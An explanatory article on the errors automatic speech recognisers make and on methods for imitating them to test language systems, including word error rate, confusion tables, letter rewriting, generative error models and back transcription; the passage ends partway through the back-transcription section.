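# Speech-recognition errors as realistic tests of language interfaces

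## What mistakes does speech recognition make, and why use them as tests?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into written text. Programs that do this, called speech recognisers, produce captions and dictated messages, and they supply the text that phone assistants, telephone agents and some robots act on. A recogniser may leave out a word, replace it with one that sounds similar, or misspell a name. A person reading a caption can often guess what the speaker meant despite a wrong word, but a program acting on the same text may book the wrong restaurant. Researchers test for this by giving a language system text with real or imitated recognition errors and checking whether it still does what the speaker asked. Such a controlled change to an input, made to see whether the system's behaviour changes, is called a perturbation.

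The error rate depends heavily on the kind of speech. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives rough figures for good recognisers of 2023 and 2024: about 1.4% of words wrong in clean audiobook recordings, 5.8% in telephone calls between strangers, 11% in calls between family members, and 25.5% at dinner parties with distant microphones. People seem to speak more slowly and clearly to machines than to each other, which makes requests to an assistant easier to recognise, but a distant microphone in a noisy room makes them harder.

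### From the spoken request to the action

The traditional way to connect speech to a language system is a cascade. A recogniser transcribes the audio, a separate text model reads the transcript and decides what to do, and often a third program reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* calls this design a "chained voice pipeline" and recommends it to developers who want to inspect the text between stages or replace one stage without changing the others. Cascades remain common. In one comparison in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, seven of the twelve agents were cascades, including one that combined Deepgram's recogniser Nova-3 with GPT-5.4.

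Older assistants use the transcript to identify an intent (the action the user wants) and slots (details such as a time or a name). Newer agents choose a software tool and fill in its parameters, and a robot controller turns the words into movements. In all of these the text model has no access to the recording, so if the recogniser drops the word "not", the text model can recover it only by guessing from context.

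A speech-native model takes audio as input directly, so it receives the tone, emphasis and emotion that a transcript leaves out. There is evidence that some of these models build something like a transcript internally, so recognition errors may be relevant to them too. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) looked at tasks where the transcript T holds almost as much information about the right answer Y as the audio A does, so that I(A;Y) − I(T;Y) is close to zero. On such tasks, a speech-native model should behave like a cascade, in which a recogniser passes a transcript to a language model, if both contain the same language model. Billa tested this by pairing the recogniser Whisper with the language model inside each speech-native model and comparing the two systems' answers one by one.

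One of these models, Ultravox, matched its cascade very closely. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In another task, speech recognition turned "mountie" into "Amante" in a question about a subway, which removed the clue to Canada, and both systems answered New York City instead of Toronto. Billa then erased from the internal states of Ultravox and a second model, Qwen2-Audio, the directions from which one can predict the text. Accuracy fell to almost zero in both, while erasing a random part of the same size did far less damage on the tasks that depend only on the words. However, Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matching cascade much less often than Ultravox did, and Billa examined the internal states of only these two of the four speech-native models in the study. Google's Gemini is available only as an online service that does not expose its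 internal states, and Billa left out Phi-4-Multimodal because its architecture is very different. A test that feeds in faulty text applies directly to a cascade but only by analogy to a speech-native model, and how good the analogy is probably differs from model to model.

### Counting the errors

To count errors one needs a reference text, the words that the speaker meant or said, and lines it up with the transcript word by word, using as few edits as possible. A wrong word in place of the right one is a substitution, a missing word is a deletion, and an extra word is an insertion. The word error rate (WER) is their sum divided by the number of words N in the reference text:

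WER = (S + D + I) / N

For *NoiseQA*, a study of question answering with imperfect input, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) had people read questions aloud and ran the recordings through three recognisers. One question, 11 words long, was "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" Google's recogniser transcribed "Panthers" as "Santa's" and left out "were". One substitution and one deletion give a word error rate of 2/11, or 18%. The other two recognisers, the open-source ESPnet and Kaldi, did much worse on the same question.

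| Recogniser | Transcript | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | how many Santa's defense players selected for the Pro Bowl | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18% |
| ESPnet | how many pantols the tent places were slected for the probol | 5 | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| Kaldi | how many friends tons of defence (unknown) for the (unknown) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 64% |

ESPnet and Kaldi have the same WER but fail in different ways. Kaldi could output only words from a fixed vocabulary and put an "unknown" marker where none of them fitted. ESPnet assembled words from smaller pieces, so it could spell a name that never occurred in its training data, but it could also invent words such as "pantols" and "probol". Whisper and similar current recognisers also build their output from letters or word pieces, so the unknown marker belongs mostly to older systems. Google has the lowest WER, but its error may be the most likely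 of the three to mislead the program that reads the transcript. "Santa's defense players" is made of ordinary English words, whereas an unknown marker shows a gap and "probol" looks odd.

The split into substitutions, deletions and insertions is less reliable than the total number of errors. WER uses the alignment with the fewest edits, which in the Kaldi row pairs "were" with "defence", an implausible confusion. Pairing "defense" with "defence" makes more sense to a human reader but takes nine edits instead of seven. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) constructs a five-word example in which eleven different alignments tie at five errors, so the error labels are arbitrary even though the total is certain. WER can also exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors but don't add to N, the number of words in the reference transcript.

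Then there is the choice of reference text. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven current recognisers on dictated messages and kept two references: the script that the reader was supposed to read, and what the reader actually said, with all the repeats and self-corrections. The two differed in 85 of 106 English messages. Against the script, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had a WER of 6.9% in a quiet room, and the same system with a setting that tidies up hesitations had 3.9%. Against the words actually spoken, the figures were 3.7% and 4.6%, a difference within chance. Both comparisons are legitimate. Someone testing an assistant usually cares about the first, because the user wants the assistant to act on the message and not on the stumbles. (The team works for a dictation company, and the English in this set comes from a single reader, so its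 exact percentages should not travel far.)

WER is still the common metric. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) used it to rank 86 models as of March 2026, but warns that a single metric is not enough. WER poorly predicts how much transcription errors harm the system that reads the transcript, as later sections discuss.

### What the errors look like

Most of the typical errors come from confusing similar sounds. In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) give examples collected for their toolkit LAUG. "Leicester" became "lester", and "for 3 people" became "free people", an error that crosses a word boundary and loses the number. *Beyond WER* (2026), on accented conversation, gives the example of "tea break" transcribed as "the break". The result is often a real word, so a spellchecker is little help.

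Numbers change form even when the recogniser gets them right. LAUG's recogniser turned "13:45" into "thirteen forty five", which WER counts as one substitution and two insertions unless the tester first converts both texts to a common format. Current systems still change the form of numbers, in both directions. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR spelled out 68% of the numbers that the script had in digits, and two AssemblyAI models turned over 40% of the spelled-out numbers into digits. A person reading the message hardly notices the change, but a program that looks for a time in digits might fail to find it.

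Speech recognizers also put word boundaries in the wrong place. *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding* (Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, 2023) describes recognition errors as edits, including splitting "today" into "to day" and joining "run in" with a hyphen. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) reports a real case in which Whisper, given an irrelevant text as its prompt, split the Dutch "cameraploeg" (camera crew) into "camera ploeg". The WER formula counts two errors in that one word, a WER of 200%, although any Dutch reader would understand the transcript.

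Errors in punctuation and capital letters are easy to overlook because most scoring removes both beforehand. When Ravichander and colleagues did their work, recognisers typically left out punctuation, and removing only the punctuation from otherwise perfect questions lowered a question-answering model's score. Current recognisers write punctuation but make mistakes in it. When Mansoor and colleagues counted wrong capitals and punctuation marks as errors, the range of error rates across systems for English speech in quiet conditions rose from 3.9–13.6% to 8.8–22.8%.

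Some errors have little to do with sound. A recogniser can skip a stretch of speech, or cut off the end of a sentence, and leave no visible gap in the text. Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost identical WER on quiet English (7.4% and 7.3%), but when the reader whispered, Zoom's left out 28% of the words and OpenAI's 1%. A recogniser can also invent text, such as a stock phrase for a recording that contains no speech.

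Where the errors fall matters as much as their kind. When Liu and colleagues put a corpus of booking dialogues through synthetic speech and an old recogniser, 14.5% of the words changed, but so did 40.8% of the slot values, which are the names, places and times that a booking depends on. *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of meeting transcripts, found a similar pattern. Names, numbers and acronyms or compound terms made up about two thirds of the errors that the researchers extracted. In Mansoor and colleagues' dictated messages, however, names were only 3–5% of the wrong words, and ordinary words were the largest group for every system. This may be because names were under 2% of all the words in those messages, while meetings are full of project names and jargon. Spreading errors evenly over a sentence will probably give the wrong proportions for both meetings and dictated messages.

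### Why not typing errors, or the worst possible input?

Simulated typing errors, which testers have long used to add noise to text, are a poor substitute for speech-recognition errors. Typing errors come from the position of the keys. The keyboard simulator in NoiseQA, which swaps letters for their neighbours in the same row, turned "What has a Lama determined to do?" into "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?" The speech version of that question contains only correctly spelled English words, but asks about a llama. Typing errors mostly change letters inside a word and leave it visibly misspelled, while a speech recogniser can substitute a different word, merge two words or skip several. A model may handle one kind of error well and the other badly, so a good score on typos is weak evidence of how well it handles speech.

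Adversarial attacks also differ from recognition errors in that they depend on the model under test. An attacker makes a small change to the input, runs the model, keeps the change if it brings the model closer to failure, and repeats until the model fails or the permitted changes run out. Recognition errors come from the audio and the recogniser, so they are the same whichever text model follows. A tester can therefore give the same faulty transcripts to several models and compare the results. The failure rate also gives some indication of how often users will meet a failure, to the extent that the transcripts resemble those that occur in use. An attack shows that a damaging input exists, but not whether anyone would produce it by speaking.

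For that reason, Ravichander and colleagues say they built their test sets to learn how useful systems would be to people who have to speak their questions, including people with visual or motor impairments who cannot realistically type, rather than to break the systems. Kubis and colleagues similarly distinguish their method from an attack, which looks only for inputs that make a model worse. Their method also records cases where a recognition error changes one wrong answer into another or turns a wrong answer into the right one.

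A few hundred transcripts with natural errors may not include a rare mistake with serious consequences, and even if they do, an average over mostly ordinary mistakes can hide it. If a system can move money or machinery, that is a reason to search for bad cases as well, but the results of that search don't measure how often recognition errors cause harm.

### What counts as the right answer

Suppose a caller asks for a table for 3 people and the transcript says "free people". A system that records "free" fails if the tester judges it against the original request, but passes if the tester works out the correct answer from the faulty transcript.

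Liu and colleagues took the first approach in their speech test. They changed the expected slot values to match the transcript, so "lester" became the right answer when the user had said "leicester", and they removed values that had changed beyond recognition, along with their labels. This is defensible for testing whether a language-understanding model can interpret the text it receives. But it is too lenient for measuring whether callers get what they want, especially with the worst misrecognitions, which are left out of the scoring.

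Kubis and colleagues compared the model's output with the expected answer for the reference text, both before and after recognition. OpenAI's advice to developers applies the same standard to the final result, such as checking that a booking assistant saved the correct appointment. Sometimes the transcript no longer contains what the user said, and no text model could recover "Panthers" from "friends tons of" without other information. This still counts as a failure of the cascade, since the user did not get an answer, but it would be unfair to blame the text model. A voice agent can ask the caller to repeat the name, which a question-answering benchmark usually does not allow. A tester who judges the agent against the user's original goal can give it credit for asking.

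## How can recognition errors be imitated by editing text?

A tester who has written requests but no recordings needs a program that adds recognition errors to the text. The program has to choose which words to change and what to put in their place. The simulators below differ mainly in how much evidence from real recognisers goes into those choices. None of them processes audio when it runs, although most have learned from recordings beforehand. Researchers built most of them to produce training data that gets a model used to faulty transcripts. Such data benefits from variety, but a test meant to show how often users will meet a failure needs errors in roughly the right proportions.

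### Random edits

The crudest method deletes, replaces or inserts words at random until a set share of the text has changed. In a typical version, described in *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a program picks 30% of the sentences in each training batch and corrupts a third of their words, drawing every replacement at random from the vocabulary. *Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) still uses this method, but on phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Its lip-reading system turns video into phonemes, and a second model turns the phonemes into sentences. To prepare the second model for mistakes, the researchers change about 20% of the phonemes, choosing insertion, deletion or substitution with equal probability.

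Random word edits need only a word list and an error rate, so they work for any language straight away. But they ignore how words sound. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "light" is as likely to become "parliament" as "night", and the chance of either is one in ten thousand per replacement. Splitting the edits equally among substitutions, deletions and insertions is also unrealistic. In *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies*, Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues (2019) examined requests that real users had spoken to MovieBot, an Alexa program that talks about films. Substitutions made up 48% of the recogniser's errors, deletions 33% and insertions 19%, so equal thirds would insert too many words. A tester can correct the shares only by counting errors in real transcripts, and anyone who has those can do better than random edits.

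Random edits also spread errors too evenly. Wang, Fazel-zarandi and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, used restaurant dialogues whose transcripts had a WER of 27.9%, yet 45% of the test requests contained no errors. Other requests were entirely wrong, such as "Danish", which was transcribed as "the address", and "seafood", which became "is serve". In about 54% of the requests that their models misclassified, the transcript shared no word with the reference text. A program that corrupts each word independently will produce too few error-free requests and too few entirely wrong ones, except where requests are very short.

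Some testers instead misspell words at a set rate. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, misspelled 15% of the words in travel and assistant requests, using a public collection of people's actual spelling mistakes ("buk a flight from San Jose to NYC"). The method is sensible for typed conversations with bots, which they were studying, but as an imitation of speech recognition it has the faults described in the previous section.

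Random editing has one good use, as a baseline. Wang and colleagues' 2020 study included a simulator that draws replacements uniformly from the vocabulary, to test whether their more elaborate simulator justified its added complexity. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) makes a similar comparison for models that correct transcripts.

A small improvement is to allow only replacements that sound like the original, which requires a pronouncing dictionary but still no recordings. Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *An Approach to Improve Robustness of NLP Systems against ASR Errors*, built such a simulator as a baseline. It lists the words that differ from the original by only a few phonemes and draws one with probability proportional to its frequency in ordinary text. For "good", it draws "would" 39% of the time, "should" 37% and "could" 23%,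 while "wood", "hood" and "goode" share about 1%. The replacements are real words that sound roughly right, but the simulator treats every change of one phoneme alike. "Could" sounds closer to "good" than "should" does, because its first sound differs from that of "good" only in whether the vocal cords vibrate. The simulator still chooses "should" more often because it is more common in text. It also always replaces one word with one word, so it never drops a word or moves a word boundary.

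### Confusion tables

Replacements are better when they are based on counts of the mistakes a recogniser has actually made. The idea comes from work on dialogue systems, where developers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to teach a voice assistant when to carry out a request and when to check it first. This takes far more conversations than real users will supply, so a program plays the user. In Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues' set-up, for example, the assistant gained 1 point for carrying out the right request, lost 1 for carrying out the wrong one, and lost 0.33 for asking the user to confirm. If the simulated user's words always arrived intact, asking would only lose points, and the assistant would learn not to check. Schatzmann, Thomson and Young published a simulator that adds recognition errors to those words in 2007, and Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues later extended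 it at Amazon.

The simplest confusion table has a row for every word that a speaker may say and a column for every word that a recogniser may write, with an extra column for "deleted". To fill it in, one aligns each transcript with its reference text, as when computing WER, and counts. If M(i, j) is the number of times that word i came out as word j, the simulator replaces word i with word j with probability

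p(j | i) = M(i, j) / Σₙ M(i, n)

where the sum runs over the whole row. The row normally includes the word itself, which stands for correct recognition. Most draws therefore change nothing, and a word that the recogniser often got wrong will often change. This is how the table settles both questions at once, which words to damage and what to put there.

Cui and colleagues give a real row for the phrase "what is". Of the 33 errors on this phrase in their transcripts, 15 turned it into "what's", 11 deleted it, 4 turned it into "and", 2 into "with" and 1 into "uh what's". Once the simulator has decided to damage the phrase, the probability that it deletes it is therefore 11/33. The row omits correct recognitions because their version chooses 10% of the positions beforehand and damages only those. Cui and colleagues object to such a fixed rate because real errors fall more often on some words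 than on others. The most frequent error, "what's", is harmless to almost any program, although it counts as two errors under WER.

The row belongs to a phrase of two words, and this matters. A table of single words cannot turn "for 3" into "free", because two words have become one. Schatzmann's table therefore has rows for fragments of any length, and the simulator has to cut a new sentence into fragments before it can look them up. It goes from left to right. Each word joins the fragment before it with probability

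freq(previous fragment + this word) / freq(previous fragment)

and otherwise starts a new one. Suppose that "turn" occurs 200 times in the data and "turn on" 150 times. Then "on" joins "turn" three times out of four, and the simulator looks up "turn on" as a unit. For each fragment it draws a replacement from the row, independently of the others.

Building such a table requires a lot of data: recordings, human transcripts, and the recogniser's output on the same recordings. The data should also come from a similar domain. Wang and colleagues at Amazon built one table from 10,000 transcribed requests about films, tickets and restaurants, and applied it to the restaurant dialogues mentioned above. The requests contained only 43% of the different words in those dialogues, so more than half of the vocabulary had no row in the table. They contained 13% of the two-word sequences and 4% of the three-word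 sequences.

Schatzmann and his co-authors did not specify what to do with a word that has no row. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues use the row of the known word with the most similar spelling. If the recogniser's overall WER is 20%, the simulator leaves the unseen word unchanged 80% of the time and otherwise draws a replacement from that row. This keeps the error rate reasonable, but the replacement is a mishearing of a different word. The problem mostly affects names, which are the words most likely to be new.

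Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues also found a problem with short requests. If a recogniser once transcribed a whole phrase as a single word, the table can end up with strange entries for parts of the phrase. Suppose "turn it off" once came out as "tariff". Alignment pairs "tariff" with one of the three words, perhaps "off", so the simulator may later change a request of just "off" to "tariff". One-word requests accounted for 15% of the errors in their test of the simulator's effect on language understanding. Deleting implausible entries helps but lowers the WER, so the remaining entries then need reweighting.

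Recognisers often output a confidence score with the words, and a dialogue system uses it to decide whether to ask again. A text simulator has no audio to score, so it must generate the score another way. Schatzmann's method draws one at random from the scores that the recogniser gave to correct transcripts if the simulated transcript is correct, or to faulty transcripts if it contains errors. The Amazon team trained a model to predict the score from the correct text and its transcript, which raised the correlation with the real scores from 0.38 to 0.78. The prediction cannot be exact, because a recogniser may output the same words with high confidence for a clear recording and low confidence for a noisy one.

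#### Setting the error rate

By design, a table reproduces the WER of the data behind it if the new sentences are similar. Testers usually want several levels of difficulty, however. Wang and colleagues adjust each word's own error rate by the rule

(1 − new rate of the word) / (1 − old rate of the word) = (1 − new overall WER) / (1 − old overall WER)

Every word's chance of being recognized correctly is multiplied by the same factor, so difficult words stay more difficult than easy ones. If the overall WER rises from 10% to 20%, the factor is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. A word that was wrong 5% of the time is then wrong 16% of the time, and one that was wrong 40% of the time is wrong 47% of the time.

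The rule works less well for lowering the error rate. Going from 27.9% to 15% multiplies each word's chance of being right by 1.18, so a word that was right 95% of the time would then be right 112% of the time. Capping the chance at 100% leaves the text with somewhat more errors than intended. Scaling in either direction also raises a more basic doubt, because it changes only how often the same mistakes occur, and a recogniser in a noisier room probably makes different mistakes as well.

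#### What a table leaves out

Inserted words are hard to represent in a table because they have no counterpart in the reference text and so belong to no row. *Adaptive Natural Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning* (Ohashi and Higashinaka, 2022) used a table that covered only substitutions and deletions to teach a system to phrase its replies in words that are hard to mishear. In the mildest noise tested, the transcripts of synthetic speech behind the table had 19.9 errors per 100 words, and 9.1 of those were insertions, so nearly half of the errors were of a kind the simulator could not produce. Fragment tables can produce some insertions, for example by changing "what is" to "uh what's".

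The more serious limits come from drawing each replacement separately. The simulator ignores the rest of the sentence, whereas a recogniser favours word sequences that make sense together. A table also cannot produce errors missing from its data, apart from new combinations of old ones. Nor can it reproduce failures in which the recogniser stops following the speech altogether. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), on invented text in speech recognition, gives the example of a transcript that repeats "ay" nine times in place of "I will go to New York City!" In another example, a sentence about Captain Lake not looking like a London dandy becomes a fluent question about somebody called Annabel.

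### Rewriting letters from a recogniser's own guesses

Human transcripts are the expensive part of a confusion table. *Robust Unstructured Knowledge Access in Conversational Dialogue with ASR Errors* (Tam, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to build one without them. Many recognisers can output a list of the best candidate transcripts for a recording, and aligning the candidates shows which words were alternatives for the same position. In one of the paper's recordings, the candidates for the fourth word of "ok do they deliver" were "delver", "deliver", "delo", "over", "lover", "del" and "dolo".

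Nobody needs to know which of these the speaker said. The method takes every possible pair of candidates (21 pairs for seven words) as two words that the recogniser finds hard to tell apart, and lines them up letter by letter:

```
d e l i v e r
d e l * v e r
```

Here the letter "i", in fourth place, is aligned with an asterisk, which marks a deletion. Counting such cases over all pairs gives Pr(t | s, i), the probability that the letter s at position i in a word becomes t, where t is a letter or an asterisk. For example, Pr(* | i, 4) is the probability that an "i" in fourth place is deleted. The probability depends on position because the same letter may be more likely to change later in a word than at the start.

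The simulator damages a word by making one, two or three edits, with equal probability. For each edit, it picks a position at random. With probability 0.9 it replaces the letter there with a draw from Pr(t | s, i), and with probability 0.1 it inserts a letter after that position, using a separate table of insertions. Tam and colleagues damage at most two words per request because they worry that damaging more would destroy the meaning.

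Because the simulator combines learned and arbitrary choices, its letter changes are realistic, but how often a given word goes wrong, and where in the word, is mostly a matter of chance. For example, the direct way to turn "deliver" into "delver" requires one edit (probability 1/3), at the fourth of seven positions (1/7), of the replacement type (0.9). The product is 4.3%, which still has to be multiplied by Pr(* | i, 4). The simulator will therefore rarely make the error this way, however often the real recogniser makes it.

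Unlike a table, the simulator can corrupt words it has never seen. "Alimentum" becomes "alimentm" or "alimetum", and "wifi" becomes "wifr", "wivi" or "wrfi". Tam and colleagues consider this variety essential because a model trained on a fixed list of errors might memorise the list. Most of the simulator's outputs are not words, but this is less of a drawback for their purpose because their transcripts came from wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that usually spells its output letter by letter and can therefore write things like "taff ally" for "possibly". A recogniser that strongly prefers dictionary words would make few errors like "wrfi".

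Even for wav2vec 2.0, the simulator cannot reproduce many errors. It makes at most three edits to a word and never splits one, so it cannot turn "possibly" into "taff ally", which differs in six letters and contains a space. It also cannot turn "by chance" into "o ea", another error in the same data, or delete a word unless the word is very short. The method needs no human transcripts, but it does need recordings and a recogniser that outputs its alternative guesses as well as its best one.

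### Language models that write errors

A confusion table works on a word or short phrase, and letter rewriting works on a single letter. A language model can use the whole sentence, and it can learn to write mistakes from examples.

Cui and colleagues ran three public collections of recorded English sentences, about 1.17 million recordings in all, through a commercial recogniser. They threw away every transcript that matched its reference text, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and were left with about 930,000 pairs of clean and faulty text. On these they trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI had released. Each training example consists of the clean sentence, a separator, the faulty sentence and an end marker. Training adjusts the model to maximise

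Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

which is the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. When the model reaches the faulty half, "everything before it" includes the complete clean sentence and the errors made so far. It can therefore learn that one mistake makes another more likely, which neither a table nor a letter rewriter can represent.

To produce a new error, one gives the model a clean sentence and the separator and lets it continue. At each step it draws at random from the most probable tokens, as many as are needed to reach a combined probability of 0.9. From "The priest tied the knot" it produced "The priest told the knot", "The priest down the knot", "The priest tied the night" and "The priest to you, you." Since some outputs wander too far, Cui and colleagues measure how far each one is from the original in sound:

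phone edit rate = (phoneme edits between the two sentences) / (phonemes in the original)

The original sentence has 15 phonemes. Replacing "knot" with "night" changes one of them, a rate of 0.07, while "The priest to you, you." has a rate of 0.47. Both are well below the generous limit of 1.0, above which outputs were discarded.

The filter makes sense for sound-alike errors, but it makes it harder to imitate a recogniser that invents text. The question about Annabel shares hardly any sounds with the sentence about Captain Lake, so a strict limit would remove such output. The model was also trained only on sentences with errors, although a large share of real requests come through intact. To get realistic proportions, a tester would have to mix in clean sentences by hand.

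Error rates are also harder to set than with a table, because there are no rows to adjust. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, dealt with this by training four generators. They transcribed over 1,000 hours of speech with Whisper-Tiny, the smallest version of OpenAI's recogniser, and sorted the transcripts by WER into four bands: below 10%, 10–20%, 20–30% and 30–40%. For each band, they trained a copy of Tiny-Llama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 80,000 pairs. They then used the generators to add errors to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. This is one of the few simulators here that was used to test models from the start.

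The four generators produced texts with WERs of 17.2%, 19.7%, 23.7% and 31.5%. Three of these are inside the intended band, but the generator trained on transcripts with less than 10% errors produced 17.2%, perhaps because exam questions, with their abbreviations and technical terms, differ from the sentences that people read aloud for speech collections. The tests therefore have no nearly clean level, which is the level closest to what a good recogniser produces in a quiet room.

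In one sample, the clean question begins "An American firm moves a manufacturing plant" and asks how this will affect gross domestic product (GDP) in two countries. In the damaged version, "An" is "and", "moves a" is "moved", "How will" is "how well" and "GDP" is "g p". A later "in" is missing. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, that is seven errors in 28 words, or 25%. The mistakes involve short, unstressed words and an abbreviation, and a reader could take the result for a real transcript. They are typical of a small recogniser, though, and Whisper-Tiny is much weaker than the recognisers in current products. Wang and colleagues in Singapore also acknowledge that the simulation may lose some features of real noise, even with real examples to learn from.

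A trained generator is the least restricted of the text-only methods, since it can drop, merge or invent words. In practice, the errors it can produce depend on its training pairs. Both teams took their pairs mostly from recordings of people reading single sentences aloud, which contain few of the hesitations, interruptions and overlapping voices of real conversation.

Builders of correction models, which repair transcripts after recognition, use much the same techniques to obtain training data. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey of that field, lists tables from commercial dialogue systems, sound-alike substitution and generators based on language models. It also mentions running existing recordings through a deliberately weak recogniser as an easy alternative.

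### One command, four methods

The following table compares the methods on the command "turn on the light". *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) gives "turn on the night" and "turn on the line" as possible misrecognitions of this command. The outputs in the table are made-up examples of what each method tends to produce. No one ran the simulators on this command.

| Method | Illustrative outputs | How they arise |
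|---|---|---|
| Random edits | turn the light; turn on marble light; turn on the lighr | One word of four deleted, replaced from a word list, or mistyped |
| Confusion table | turn on the night; turn the light | Draws from the rows for "light" and "turn on" |
| Letter rewriting | turn on the ligt; turn om the light | One letter deleted or replaced |
| Trained language model | turn on the line; turn on delight; turn on the lights | The whole sentence rewritten with similar sounds |

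Random deletion and a confusion table can both change "turn on the light" to "turn the light", but at different rates. For example, if the table's row for "turn on" holds 95 correct recognitions, 4 cases of "turn" and 1 of "turned", the table replaces "turn on" with "turn" 4 times in 100. Random deletion drops "on", "the" and "light" equally often, even though a recogniser is more likely to lose a short unstressed word than the noun at the end.

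Letter rewriting can also change "turn on the light" to "turn on the night", by replacing one letter with probability Pr(n | l, 1). The chance of picking a single replacement at the first letter of "light" is 1/3 × 1/5 × 0.9, or 6%, before multiplying by that probability. Most outputs of letter rewriting will look like "ligt", and an assistant that can handle misspellings will probably switch the light on anyway. "Turn on the night" is harder, because every word is spelled correctly and the assistant has to notice that the request makes no sense. "Turn on the lights" counts as an error under WER, but whether it does any harm depends on how many lights there are in the room.

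A test made by rewriting letters may be easier than one made with a confusion table at the same WER, or at least difficult in a different way. Wang and colleagues' 2024 study suggests one reason. Language models read text in pieces, and a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar pieces, whereas recognition errors usually leave whole words. Misspellings can therefore be harmful too, but through a different mechanism.

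### Avoiding the habits of one recogniser

A table or generator learned from one recogniser reproduces that recogniser's errors. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding*, argue that this bias has an identifiable cause and propose a way to remove it. In one of their examples, "Read the cue", one recogniser may get "Read" right every time while another transcribes it as "Lead". A generator trained on the first recogniser will never change that word, so a model trained on the generator's output will be unprepared for the second recogniser's error.

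Their argument is about cause and effect. Let x be a word that somebody says, t what appears in the transcript, and z a marker that is 1 if the recogniser gets the word wrong and 0 otherwise. In real speech recognition the word affects the audio, the audio affects whether an error happens, and the error affects the transcript. Collecting training data for a generator adds a step. Researchers such as Cui and colleagues keep only the sentences with errors, so now z determines which sentences are in the data. An ordinary generator learns

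P(t | x) = Σ_z P(t | x, z) · P(z | x)

and the last factor, the probability that this particular word goes wrong, comes from a sample that the recogniser's own failures selected. Jung and colleagues replace it with a probability that is the same for every word:

P(t | do(x)) = Σ_z P(t | x, z) · P(z)

The notation do(x) comes from causal inference. It means the result of setting x from outside, as in an experiment, rather than observing it in data that something else has selected.

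One method selects each token for replacement with a set probability, 0.15 for one benchmark and 0.21 for another. A small neural network then writes the replacement. If it writes nothing, the token is deleted; one token makes a substitution, and several make an insertion. The network also receives the pronunciation of each token, and training rewards it for replacements that sound similar, such as "queue" for "cue". The reasoning is that all recognisers confuse similar sounds, even if they differ in other ways.

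The criticism of earlier methods seems right, since a generator does inherit the weaknesses of its recogniser, and dropping the correct sentences makes this worse. The remedy is more questionable. Jung and colleagues assume that all words have the same average error rate across recognisers, which is hardly true, since rare names and unstressed words are difficult for nearly every recogniser. Their formula follows from a diagram of the data collection in which the word does not influence whether an error occurs, but in their own diagram of real speech recognition it does. The intervention therefore removes the genuine link between word and error along with the accidental one.

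It also leaves the other factor, P(t | x, z), largely unchanged. The network learned what to write in place of a damaged word from the errors of one recogniser, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, and only the emphasis on pronunciation makes it less likely to repeat DeepSpeech's particular choices.

The program also doesn't fully control the error rate. P(z) was set to 0.45 to resemble DeepSpeech's WER of 46% on the same sentences, but the output had a WER of 66%. Part of the reason may be that the program decides whether to alter each token separately, and long words consist of several tokens. If each token has a 45% chance of being altered, a two-token word has a 70% chance of containing an error. The output was still closer to DeepSpeech's WER than the paper's version of Cui and colleagues' generator, which reached 76%.

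In the published samples, working token by token turned "as bestial" into "as best atial" and "only labored the gags" into "only labored labor thes gag". Some of these changes look more like rewritten letters than speech-recognition errors. Jung and colleagues note that their method is less likely to replace a whole sequence of two or three words, and that accents and dialects may cause errors unlike any in its training data.

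The method is more useful for training than for testing. It alters words that one recogniser gets right, which helps in training because another recogniser may get them wrong. In a test, however, these changes would make an assistant's score reflect errors on easy words that few recognisers make. A tester who knows which recogniser a product uses is probably better off with a simulator that reproduces that recogniser's errors.

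## How does speaking the text aloud by machine and transcribing it work as a test?

Running a speech recogniser produces its mistakes more directly than editing text to imitate them, but it requires audio. Text-to-speech (TTS) software can supply the audio by reading the text aloud in a synthetic voice, and the recogniser then transcribes it. Researchers used this process, called back transcription, to produce training data for programs that correct transcripts before Kubis and colleagues developed it into a systematic test in 2023.

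### The procedure, step by step

The tester starts with written requests to an assistant, each labelled with its intent and slots. A text-to-speech program reads each request aloud, and a speech recogniser transcribes the audio. The tester then runs the language-understanding model on both the original request and the transcript, and stores five items. The request in this example is made up, but Kubis and colleagues list both errors ("mail" for "email" and "emmy" for "amy") among those from their experiments.

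| Stored item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference text | email amy about lunch |
| Transcript | mail emmy about lunch |
| Expected answer | intent: send email; person: amy |
| Answer before (model given the reference text) | intent: send email; person: amy |
| Answer after (model given the transcript) | intent: send email; person: emmy |

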